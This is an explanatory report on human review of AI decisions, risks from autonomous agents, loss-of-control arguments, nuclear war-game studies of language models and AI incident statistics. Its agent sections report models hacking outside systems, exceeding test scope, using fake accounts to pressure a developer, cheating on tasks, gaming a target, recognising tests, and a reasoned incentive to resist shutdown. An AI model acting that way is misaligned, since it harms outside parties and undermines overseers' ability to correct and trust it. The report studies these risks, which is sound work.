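To estimate whether doctors lose skill or learn from using a tool, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some doctors to use it throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. Most existing trials were not designed to detect such changes. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

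### Who is responsible when a person approves the decision?

Human review can make it harder to hold anyone answerable for a decision, although it is meant to make someone answerable. The developer can say its product only advises, as SCHUFA did about its credit scores. The organisation can say an employee made the decision, and the employee can say the system recommended the decision.

Blame can also fall on the person with the least control. Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by face recognition software. The blame then shifted to the people who had used the software. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

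How much blame a reviewer deserves depends partly on what they knew. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a person who follows the system without looking at contrary evidence they could easily check from one who has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. They associate failing to look with negligence, and they object to following the system despite the evidence because the person is no longer exercising the judgement the job requires. A loan officer with 90 seconds per file fits neither description well, because they could not really check the bank statements in that time.

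The evidence that responsibility blurs in this way is mainly individual cases and legal argument. The cases show that it happens, but not how often. The evidence on whether stressing responsibility makes people more careful is slightly better. In a hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, participants who checked the AI's recommendations thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes made them check significantly more, but emphasising their responsibility did not.

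### Which remedies have a measured effect?

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice is one of the best-supported safeguards. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw the AI's assessment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Another experiment tested three ways of making people think first, which were having them request the advice, wait for it, or record their own answer before seeing it. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, and worked about as well as explanations when the advice was right. Participants liked them less because they took more effort, so an organisation that chose its review software by user satisfaction would probably choose a less effective design.

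Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion also has a drawback. In a study of medical diagnosis, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first were more accurate overall, although wrong advice misled them more. Those who decided first sometimes stuck with their own mistakes. The better order therefore depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are.

AI explanations help much less than their popularity suggests. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect. In the group's 2026 analysis, people improved more with AI help when the AI explained itself, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. Explanations can also make good and bad advice equally persuasive. When radiologists saw heatmaps marking the areas behind an AI's suggestion, their accuracy improved if the suggestion was right, but they diagnosed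 too much disease if it was wrong. Language models can also produce false explanations, which would presumably be no better at exposing errors.

Showing how confident the AI is also had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis. Confidence figures may still help the organisation send only the doubtful cases to review. If the 10,000 least certain decisions in the earlier example contained 3,000 of the 5,000 errors, reviewers who worked exactly as before but saw only these files would correct 600 errors and create 70. That would leave 4,470 errors instead of 4,950, with a tenth of the work. If they used the time saved to read each file properly, and corrected 60% of the errors in these files while still creating 70, 3,270 errors would remain.

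Nobody would look at the other 2,000 errors, which the system made with confidence. Language models could make many such errors, because the models that Kelly and colleagues tested almost always gave a definite answer even when they were wrong. An organisation that reviews selectively would also need to check a random sample of the confident decisions.

Few studies measure selective review directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments that divide a task into parts and give each part to the human or the AI, whichever does it better. In the 2024 analysis, three experiments with a fixed division of this kind showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two alone, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that experiments with some division of labour had better results, but they treat this as a hypothesis to test.

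People and AI can also judge a case separately and then have their answers combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. With this method, nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. However, it requires a separate human judgement of every case, and most organisations automate to avoid that expense.

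## What further risks arise when AI systems act on their own decisions?

Human review can prevent harm only if it happens before a decision takes effect. An AI agent that acts on its own decisions can stop a payment or delete a record before anyone looks at the case. Agents have already taken harmful actions that nobody wanted. Some of these actions reached the computers of real organisations, though the best-documented cases happened during tests. The concerns that people could permanently lose control of more capable agents, or that society could gradually hand over too much control, still rest mainly on argument.

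### Small errors and fast actions

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI agent handle each claim from start to finish. The agent reads the form, asks for documents, checks the claimant's income, calculates the award and pays it. If it mistakes a weekly wage for a monthly one, it can pay the wrong amount even if it does every later step correctly.

The ability to notice and repair mistakes therefore matters as much as accuracy. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it also repairs nine in ten errors, it will finish with no uncorrected errors about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

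Even very capable models can also misjudge what a task is for. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. In an open-ended research task, it also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. An agent that handles benefit claims would need to follow nuanced instructions and choose the right measures of success.

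The faster an AI agent acts, the more people its mistakes can harm before staff notice. Suppose the agent closes 300 claims an hour, day and night, and 5% of the closures are wrong. If staff notice the fault after two hours, 30 people will have wrongly lost their claims, but after two weeks the number will be 5,040. The agency can reopen a claim and pay the arrears, but it can't undo an eviction that followed a missed rent payment. An error rate that is tolerable for requesting documents may therefore be far too high for stopping payments.

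### A target met in the wrong way

An agent can also follow its instructions exactly and defeat their purpose. Suppose the agency has 10,000 open claims, and a manager tells the agent to cut the backlog to 2,000 by the end of the month. Deciding a claim can take weeks, because claimants have to find payslips and tenancy agreements, whereas closing one takes seconds. The agent could give every claimant 24 hours to send documents, then close the claims of those who miss the deadline as "abandoned". If 8,000 claimants missed it, the agent would meet its target. If 60% of their claims were valid, 4,800 people would lose money the agency owed them.

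The manager could set a different target, but most simple targets have a similar weakness.

| Target | An unwanted way to meet it |
|---|---|
| Fewer open claims | Close every claim that lacks a document |
| More claims decided each week | Refuse doubtful claims without asking for more evidence |
| Fewer refusals overturned on appeal | Refuse mainly people who are unlikely to appeal |

ImpactPro, the tool that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, also had a badly chosen target, but it could do no more than rank patients wrongly. An agent with a badly chosen target acts to improve that number, so the figure that managers watch for signs of trouble looks better as the harm grows.

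The agent need not be hostile to do any of this, and officials given the same target might be tempted by the same shortcut. A language model has also learned enough about benefits from its training text to infer what the manager really wants, so it may often avoid anything this crude. But a model that can infer a rule's purpose may still break the rule. The programming agents that copied one another's cheating did so despite an explicit instruction not to.

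### From bad targets to loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions affect them. The claims agent is nowhere near this, because the agency can switch it off. The argument that more capable systems could get there has four steps:

- Capability: AI systems become able to carry out long plans, even against people who try to stop them.
- Goals: training gives some of these systems goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
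- Access: organisations connect the systems to the computers, money and people they would need.
- Failure to correct: people notice too late, or cannot agree to act, or no longer can.

A wrong goal matters so much in this argument because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes. If staff switch the claims agent off, it can't reduce the backlog. A sufficiently capable agent would therefore have a reason to stop them from doing so, even though nobody had given it survival as a goal.

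In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents smarter than anyone alive. He warns that these agents' drives may differ from those of any human overseer, and that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

The conclusion needs all four steps, so its probability is a product. Writing "|" for "given":

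The probability of losing control of an AI system is the product of four probabilities. The first is the probability that the system has the capability to cause a loss of control. The second is the probability that a system with that capability has the wrong goals. The third is the probability that such a system also has the access it needs to act on those goals. The fourth is the probability that, when all three conditions hold, the system is not corrected.

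If someone gives each step a 50% chance, the overall probability is about 6%, compared with about 41% if they give each step 80%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore lead to wide disagreement about the conclusion. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula covers only this route to losing control.

Sceptics reject different steps, and some doubt that capability will keep growing undisturbed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises a model of self-improving AI in which limited resources are the only outside disruption, arguing that institutions and political conflict also shape how technology develops. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of smooth growth, but a political delay would not make the other steps less likely.

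Others doubt that systems will have dangerous goals. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seem "pretty well aligned", meaning that they broadly try to do what people want. He remains very worried about future models. Sceptics can accept his assessment of today's models and ask why training should work worse on their successors. Those who share his worry can reply that good behaviour from a system people can still supervise is weak evidence about how a system they can't supervise will behave.

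Access looks like the easiest step to prevent, since organisations choose what to connect. It is harder to judge whether people would fail to correct a dangerous system, because companies have reacted to recent incidents. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic say they slowed part of their training to improve safety. This partly supports the sceptics, but the companies acted after the damage, and they could still switch off the systems involved.

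### Accidents, tests and arguments

The most serious recent accident happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the incident surprised OpenAI, which said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily describes one agent, whereas Benton describes hundreds. Either way, the test affected an outside company in a way OpenAI had not intended. Because it happened during a test, the incident is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work such as processing claims.

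*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four accidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. These figures don't give an accident rate, because the search deliberately included a huge range of material, much of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

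These accidents are strong evidence about what the models could access, but weaker evidence about their goals. A model that has reason to think it is in an exercise may attack a target because the exercise requires it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from the letter.

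The strongest recent evidence from a constructed test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

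Nobody had misconfigured this exercise, so it is better evidence than the four accidents that a model will exceed its permissions to pursue an assigned goal. The model did so in nine of 43 runs, which, if the runs were independent, is compatible with an underlying rate between about 11% and 35%. The model was also working on an attack without its normal safeguards, so this rate is not a reliable estimate of how often benefits agents would behave this way.

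Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of the test. More generally, Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Similarly, a hospital that tests a hiring agent on invented candidates could get misleading results if the agent treats obviously invented people differently from real ones.

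Neither the accidents nor the tests involved a lasting loss of control. The claim that future AI systems pose this risk extrapolates from those accidents and tests, and only argument supports it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment in its models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. A misaligned model acts on goals or values its developers did not intend. The estimate covers models that existed by 15 July.

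In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports this rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere, and argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most of the remaining kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

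In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low, but did not find its argument convincing enough. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

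The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. Safeguards can keep the risk low as models improve, provided the safeguards improve too, but if the risk is low because of limited capability, each more capable model weakens the reassurance. METR's agreement depends on the first of the four steps, and METR did not find the evidence on goals good enough to rely on.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

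In November, METR published a second review, this time of the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had far more access than it had for its first review, but readers can check less of its reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competing developers.

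Better access would not settle the matter, because the methods are immature. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as being at an early stage, with no agreed way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on such tests.

These reviews cover catastrophes but not ordinary wrong decisions. A model correctly rated as low risk could still close thousands of valid claims.

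### What war games reveal about military decisions

Military decisions combine speed, high stakes and irreversible actions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models are therefore more likely to advise on such decisions than to make them. The quality of that advice still matters, because people often follow wrong advice in other settings.

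Researchers study simulated nuclear crises because they cannot observe real ones. In an early and much-cited study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight invented nations over a simulated 14 days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. The models, all now obsolete, tended to escalate at unpredictable times and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

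In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with three newer models. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The 21 games had 329 turns in total. The table shows how often each model reached or passed three levels of escalation.

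| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The game sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars in the last column came about this way, but Gemini chose its war deliberately. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

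GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, a ministry that tested such a model only on crises without deadlines could have badly underestimated how far it would escalate.

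Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions and found that they chose to use nuclear weapons much less often. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and eight models answered 9,514 versions five times each. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

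GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it comes from what the studies counted. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 16 turns, so a model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still far below 64%, so the game itself probably made nuclear use more likely. Each player had a contest to win and faced a rival that was also escalating.

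The single-decision test is more informative about reliability. Jensen and colleagues changed only the order of the options between runs, yet all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also depended on the country receiving the advice. Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers when the country was North Korea and about 10% when it was the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

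Consistent answers do not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer in all five runs more often than any other model, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

The design of a simulation can largely determine the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each made one decision in a fictional contest over a resource. Some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so the experiment presented the decision as part of an academic board game in which launching was always the best move. A recommendation to launch therefore shows that a model can find the best move, but is weak evidence of what it would advise in a real war. The comparison between languages is more informative. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although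 the game was the same.

Simulations can thus show that a model's advice changes for reasons that should not matter, which makes it a poor basis for an irreversible decision. They don't establish how often a government would follow that advice, or how a system with access to real intelligence reports would behave. Multiple-choice questions also leave out answers a model might prefer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

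Many of these studies also lack a human comparison, so a high rate of escalation could partly reflect a scenario in which people would have escalated too. Jensen and colleagues, for example, collected no expert answers to their scenarios. They and Payne both cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

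### Could many reasonable delegations add up to a loss of influence?

People might lose control without any agent defying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until the loss amounted to an existential catastrophe. Ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, even without hostile systems or a sudden leap in capability.

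The argument is that people have influence over institutions because institutions have so far needed them. Employers need workers, and governments need officials to carry out policy. If AI systems replace people in more and more of these roles, institutions can function without them and have less reason to serve their interests. Changes in one area can then reinforce changes in another. A company that no longer depends on its staff can lobby for rules that suit it, and a government whose officials rely on AI for analysis may find it hard to question those rules.

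Individually sensible decisions can add up to a bad result, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 20 public agencies can each save €10 million a year by delegating their casework to AI. Each delegation also shrinks the shared pool of experienced caseworkers, which costs the 20 agencies a total of €15 million a year, or €0.75 million each. An agency that delegates therefore gains €9.25 million, whatever the others do. But if all 20 delegate, each saves €10 million and bears €15 million in costs, leaving it €5 million worse off. Loss of influence would be harder to notice than these financial losses, because it doesn't appear in any budget.

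*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss of control, as an unintentional risk that involves many systems and has no single cause. That makes it difficult for regulators, who usually assess one system at a time. Auditors examining any one of the 20 agencies could correctly find that its system was accurate, fair and cheaper than the staff it replaced.

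The main objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment is that people would resist. Jedlička argues that these accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. They depict a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although workers, voters and courts have often fought over new technologies. He also criticises them for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he argues that an invention may open a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

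In the example, the agencies could notice that they are losing experienced staff and agree to keep some of them. Robodebt partly supports Jedlička, since public opposition and legal challenges ended the scheme. But the correction was slow, as the government kept relying on income averaging for more than two and a half years after tribunal members began rejecting it.

Kulveit and colleagues have a plausible answer to this objection, which is that resistance depends on the influence people would be losing. A strike, for example, works only if the employer needs the strikers. Much therefore depends on whether people object while institutions still need them. Neither side has measured this. Jedlička offers his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, and nobody has yet observed an economy that needs few human workers.

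He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. If he is right, gradual disempowerment becomes less likely, but so does a smooth and peaceful transition.

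## Do the listed risks match recorded incidents and expert estimates?

The listed risks only partly match recorded incidents and expert estimates. Discrimination and unreliable performance are prominent in both published classifications and recorded incidents. Over-reliance, loss of human agency and opacity matter a great deal when a system makes decisions about people, but they hardly appear in the incident data. Fraud with AI-generated video and voices is much more prominent in that data than in researchers' lists. A survey of 272 experts gave a different ranking from both, with dangerous capabilities and weapons near the top. These differences don't show that any of the lists is wrong, because researchers list what they think could happen, databases contain what somebody reported, and experts estimate what they expect.

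### How an event becomes a recorded incident

Most of the figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Anyone can submit a report, and volunteer editors review it and group reports about the same event. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, based on 4,406 media reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now gives a total of 1,600 incidents.

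*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the different definitions that other collections use. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. AIAAIC, the repository behind one of the harm classifications discussed earlier, also accepts potential harm, but defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public. The incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) searches reputable news outlets and counts only harm that has happened. If a hospital discovers that its hiring model has marked down foreign certificates for three years and quietly corrects the model, no collection will include the case unless someone tells a journalist or submits a report.

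The number of incidents depends on whether a failure that recurs or harms many people counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A database that recorded Australia's Robodebt scheme as one incident would give its hundreds of thousands of victims the same weight as the single victim of a deepfake scam.

Classifying the incidents by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 incidents had labels from a detailed harm scheme developed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT team's tracker therefore uses a language model, Claude Sonnet, to sort the database's incidents into the same 24 subdomains as the MIT risk collection. According to the AI Incident Database, the team first prompts the model to summarise the incident, identify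 the harms and assign a cause and a subdomain, then prompts it again to rate how severe each harm was.

Collections of recorded incidents can show that a kind of failure has happened and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many decisions AI systems make.

### What developers, researchers and incidents emphasise

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources. The first was model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model and its limitations, from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Of 461,181 cards, only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The remaining cards mentioned 37,401 risks, many copied from other cards. The second source was the MIT collection of risks described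 by researchers, which then had 967 entries, and the third was the 869 incidents.

Human coders had already labeled the MIT entries. Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the same seven domains.

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | – | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
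| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first two domains together make up the remaining 40% or so of the researchers' risks.

Rao and colleagues conclude that misuse and misinformation account for the largest share of incidents, but this is true only if the two are combined (35%). Discrimination and toxicity is the largest single domain. They also conclude that the governance, societal and human-agency risks that researchers stress explain fewer than 15% of incidents. That figure appears to include privacy and security, since the percentages in the table add up to 14% with it (4% + 2% + 8%) and about 6% without it.

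The 27% for discrimination and toxicity includes incidents other than unfair decisions, such as hate speech and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear, after 11 rows of men, was a Barbie doll. It can also leave out unfair decisions, because wrongful refusals may be reported as technical errors.

Opacity and AI systems that pursue their own goals each account for less than 1% of the incidents. The figure for AI systems that pursue their own goals is out of date because the data end in January 2025, before the accidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems.

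The 2% figure for over-reliance and loss of agency depends heavily on how incidents are classified. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Velázquez and colleagues, which sorted incidents from the same database using the earlier language-model taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. In that study, harm to "human autonomy and integrity" was one of the two most frequent kinds. The two categories have similar names but evidently do not cover the same cases, so a reader could take either result as the share of incidents in which people lost control over their own decisions.

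### A larger collection and a more recent one

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection directly from the news. They started with about 683 million records, most of them English or Chinese news articles, and used keywords and a language model to find reports of specific AI incidents. They then grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. About two-thirds of the reports came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

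The most common subdomain was lack of capability or robustness, at 19.78%. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came second at 18.16%, followed by fraud and scams (11.75%), false information (11.08%), security vulnerabilities (9.09%) and loss of privacy (5.92%). Unfair discrimination, over-reliance, loss of agency and opacity are outside the top six, so each is at most 5.92%.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors and 22% to system failures and limitations. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Malicious actors account for 57% of incidents from 2025. The 35% figure appears to be out of date, since 426 is 35% of about 1,200 incidents, fewer than the tracker now lists.

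In the tracker, unfair discrimination has made up a shrinking share of its domain's incidents since 2020, while toxic content has made up a growing share, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. TIME reports that discrimination incidents fell in 2025, while incidents in the domain that contains over-reliance and loss of agency rose. But that increase includes cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", in which people appear to develop delusions while talking to a chatbot. It is therefore weak evidence about over-reliance in automated decision-making, such as when a loan officer follows a score without reading the file.

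| Risk | Rao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | Part of 27% | Under 6% | Shrinking share of its domain |
| Over-reliance and loss of agency | 2% together | Under 6% each | Whole domain rose in 2025 |
| Opacity | Under 1% | Under 6% | Small part of 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Most of 24% | 19.78% | Most of 22% |

The collections match most closely on unreliable performance. They differ sharply on cyberattacks, which rank second in RiskNet but account for very few of the tracker's recent misuse cases. The collections use different news sources, and labelling errors may also explain part of the gap.

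Zhang and colleagues tested their labelling model against experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds. The model scored 0.58 out of 1 on subdomains overall, but only 0.37 when each subdomain counted equally, so it did worse on the rarer ones. In a separate test, their method for grouping reports produced 476 incidents when there were only 351. RiskNet's total of 54,386 could therefore be considerably too high.

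It is less clear how reliable the tracker's labels are. One of its pages states that the language model's labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other, and that the supporting article is forthcoming (MIT AI Risk Initiative). Another states that the team has not yet completed a systematic validation study.

This uncertainty also affects the tracker's closest approximation to a count of sensitive automated decisions, which is the 35% of incidents classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act. That level covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing. In RiskNet, the language model's risk level matched the experts' only 54% of the time. The tracker uses a different model, but the task is clearly hard.

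### Why a mismatch does not refute a risk

An incident database includes only events that someone notices, links to AI and reports. Suppose that in one year criminals carry out 1,000 deepfake scams and lenders wrongly refuse loans to 100,000 people. If one in ten scams and one in 10,000 refusals are reported, the database will contain 100 scams and ten refusals. Scams will appear ten times as common as wrongful refusals, even though there were 100 times as many refusals.

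The difference in reporting rates is plausible. A deepfake scam victim soon discovers the loss, and the fake video makes a good story. The self-employed cleaner may never learn that a model helped to refuse her loan, so her case is likely to become public only if a journalist, regulator or court obtains the bank's records. Few systems that generate video, voices or images are used to decide whom to hire or lend to, but according to the MIT Risk Initiative's timeline, such generative systems now account for around half of all reported incidents.

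Slow harms are even harder to record as events. If doctors gradually become worse at finding bowel growths because they rely on a detection tool, or if AI weakens workers' bargaining power over a decade, the harm has no single date. The tracker contains at most three incidents of socioeconomic or environmental harm in any year, although 18% of the risks researchers list are in this domain. Rao and colleagues regard this emphasis as forward-looking rather than misplaced. Harms that have not happened yet, such as a permanent loss of control, have no incidents to record.

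Percentages can also mislead because they have to add up to 100. If a database records 100 cases of discrimination every year while all other incidents rise from 300 to 900, discrimination falls from 25% of the total to 10%, even though the number of people treated unfairly may not have changed.

The three sets of figures are also less independent than they seem. Rao and colleagues and the MIT team analysed the same database at different times, and RiskNet also includes that database. All three used language models to assign labels. Because different language models often make the same mistakes, agreement between GPT-4o and Claude is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams of human coders.

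A lack of recorded incidents is a good reason to think a harm is rare if the harm would be sudden, visible and easy to trace to AI, and if organisations have used the relevant systems for years. Wrongful refusals, over-reliance and opacity meet few of these conditions, so their low shares of recorded incidents should barely change a reader's estimate of how common they are.

### What 272 experts expect

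Experts can assess harms that produce no recorded incident. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them. They came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and other organisations.

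For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that could occur over the following five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and the table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
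| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

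Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. With mitigations, both fell to about 12%. Three other risks also stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

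Unfair discrimination, opacity, over-reliance and loss of agency are the risks closest to automated decisions, and none is among the five most severe. They are also outside the five that stayed above 10% with mitigations, so the experts' average for each in that scenario was between 5% and about 10%. Of the 272 participants, 163 claimed expertise in opacity, 127 in loss of agency, 111 in over-reliance and 100 in unfair discrimination.

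Over-reliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Different people answered the two questions, because experts rated severity only in their own areas but could choose any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside an expert's field may be more salient, or that experts care about harms the severity scale does not capture well.

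The design of the scale supports the second explanation. None of its ten areas covers lost skills, psychological harm or lost autonomy, so an expert rating over-reliance would have to express its harm as deaths, financial losses or rights violations. Opacity also fits poorly on a scale of harms, as it does in a list of them.

The experts' ranking differs from the incident record partly because the experts were asked about severity. They ranked concentration of power near the top, though it is almost absent from the databases, and left capability failures, which are common in the databases, out of their top five. The ranking and the incident record can both be accurate if unreliable systems cause many small harms and concentrated power could cause a few enormous ones.

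### What counts as a catastrophe
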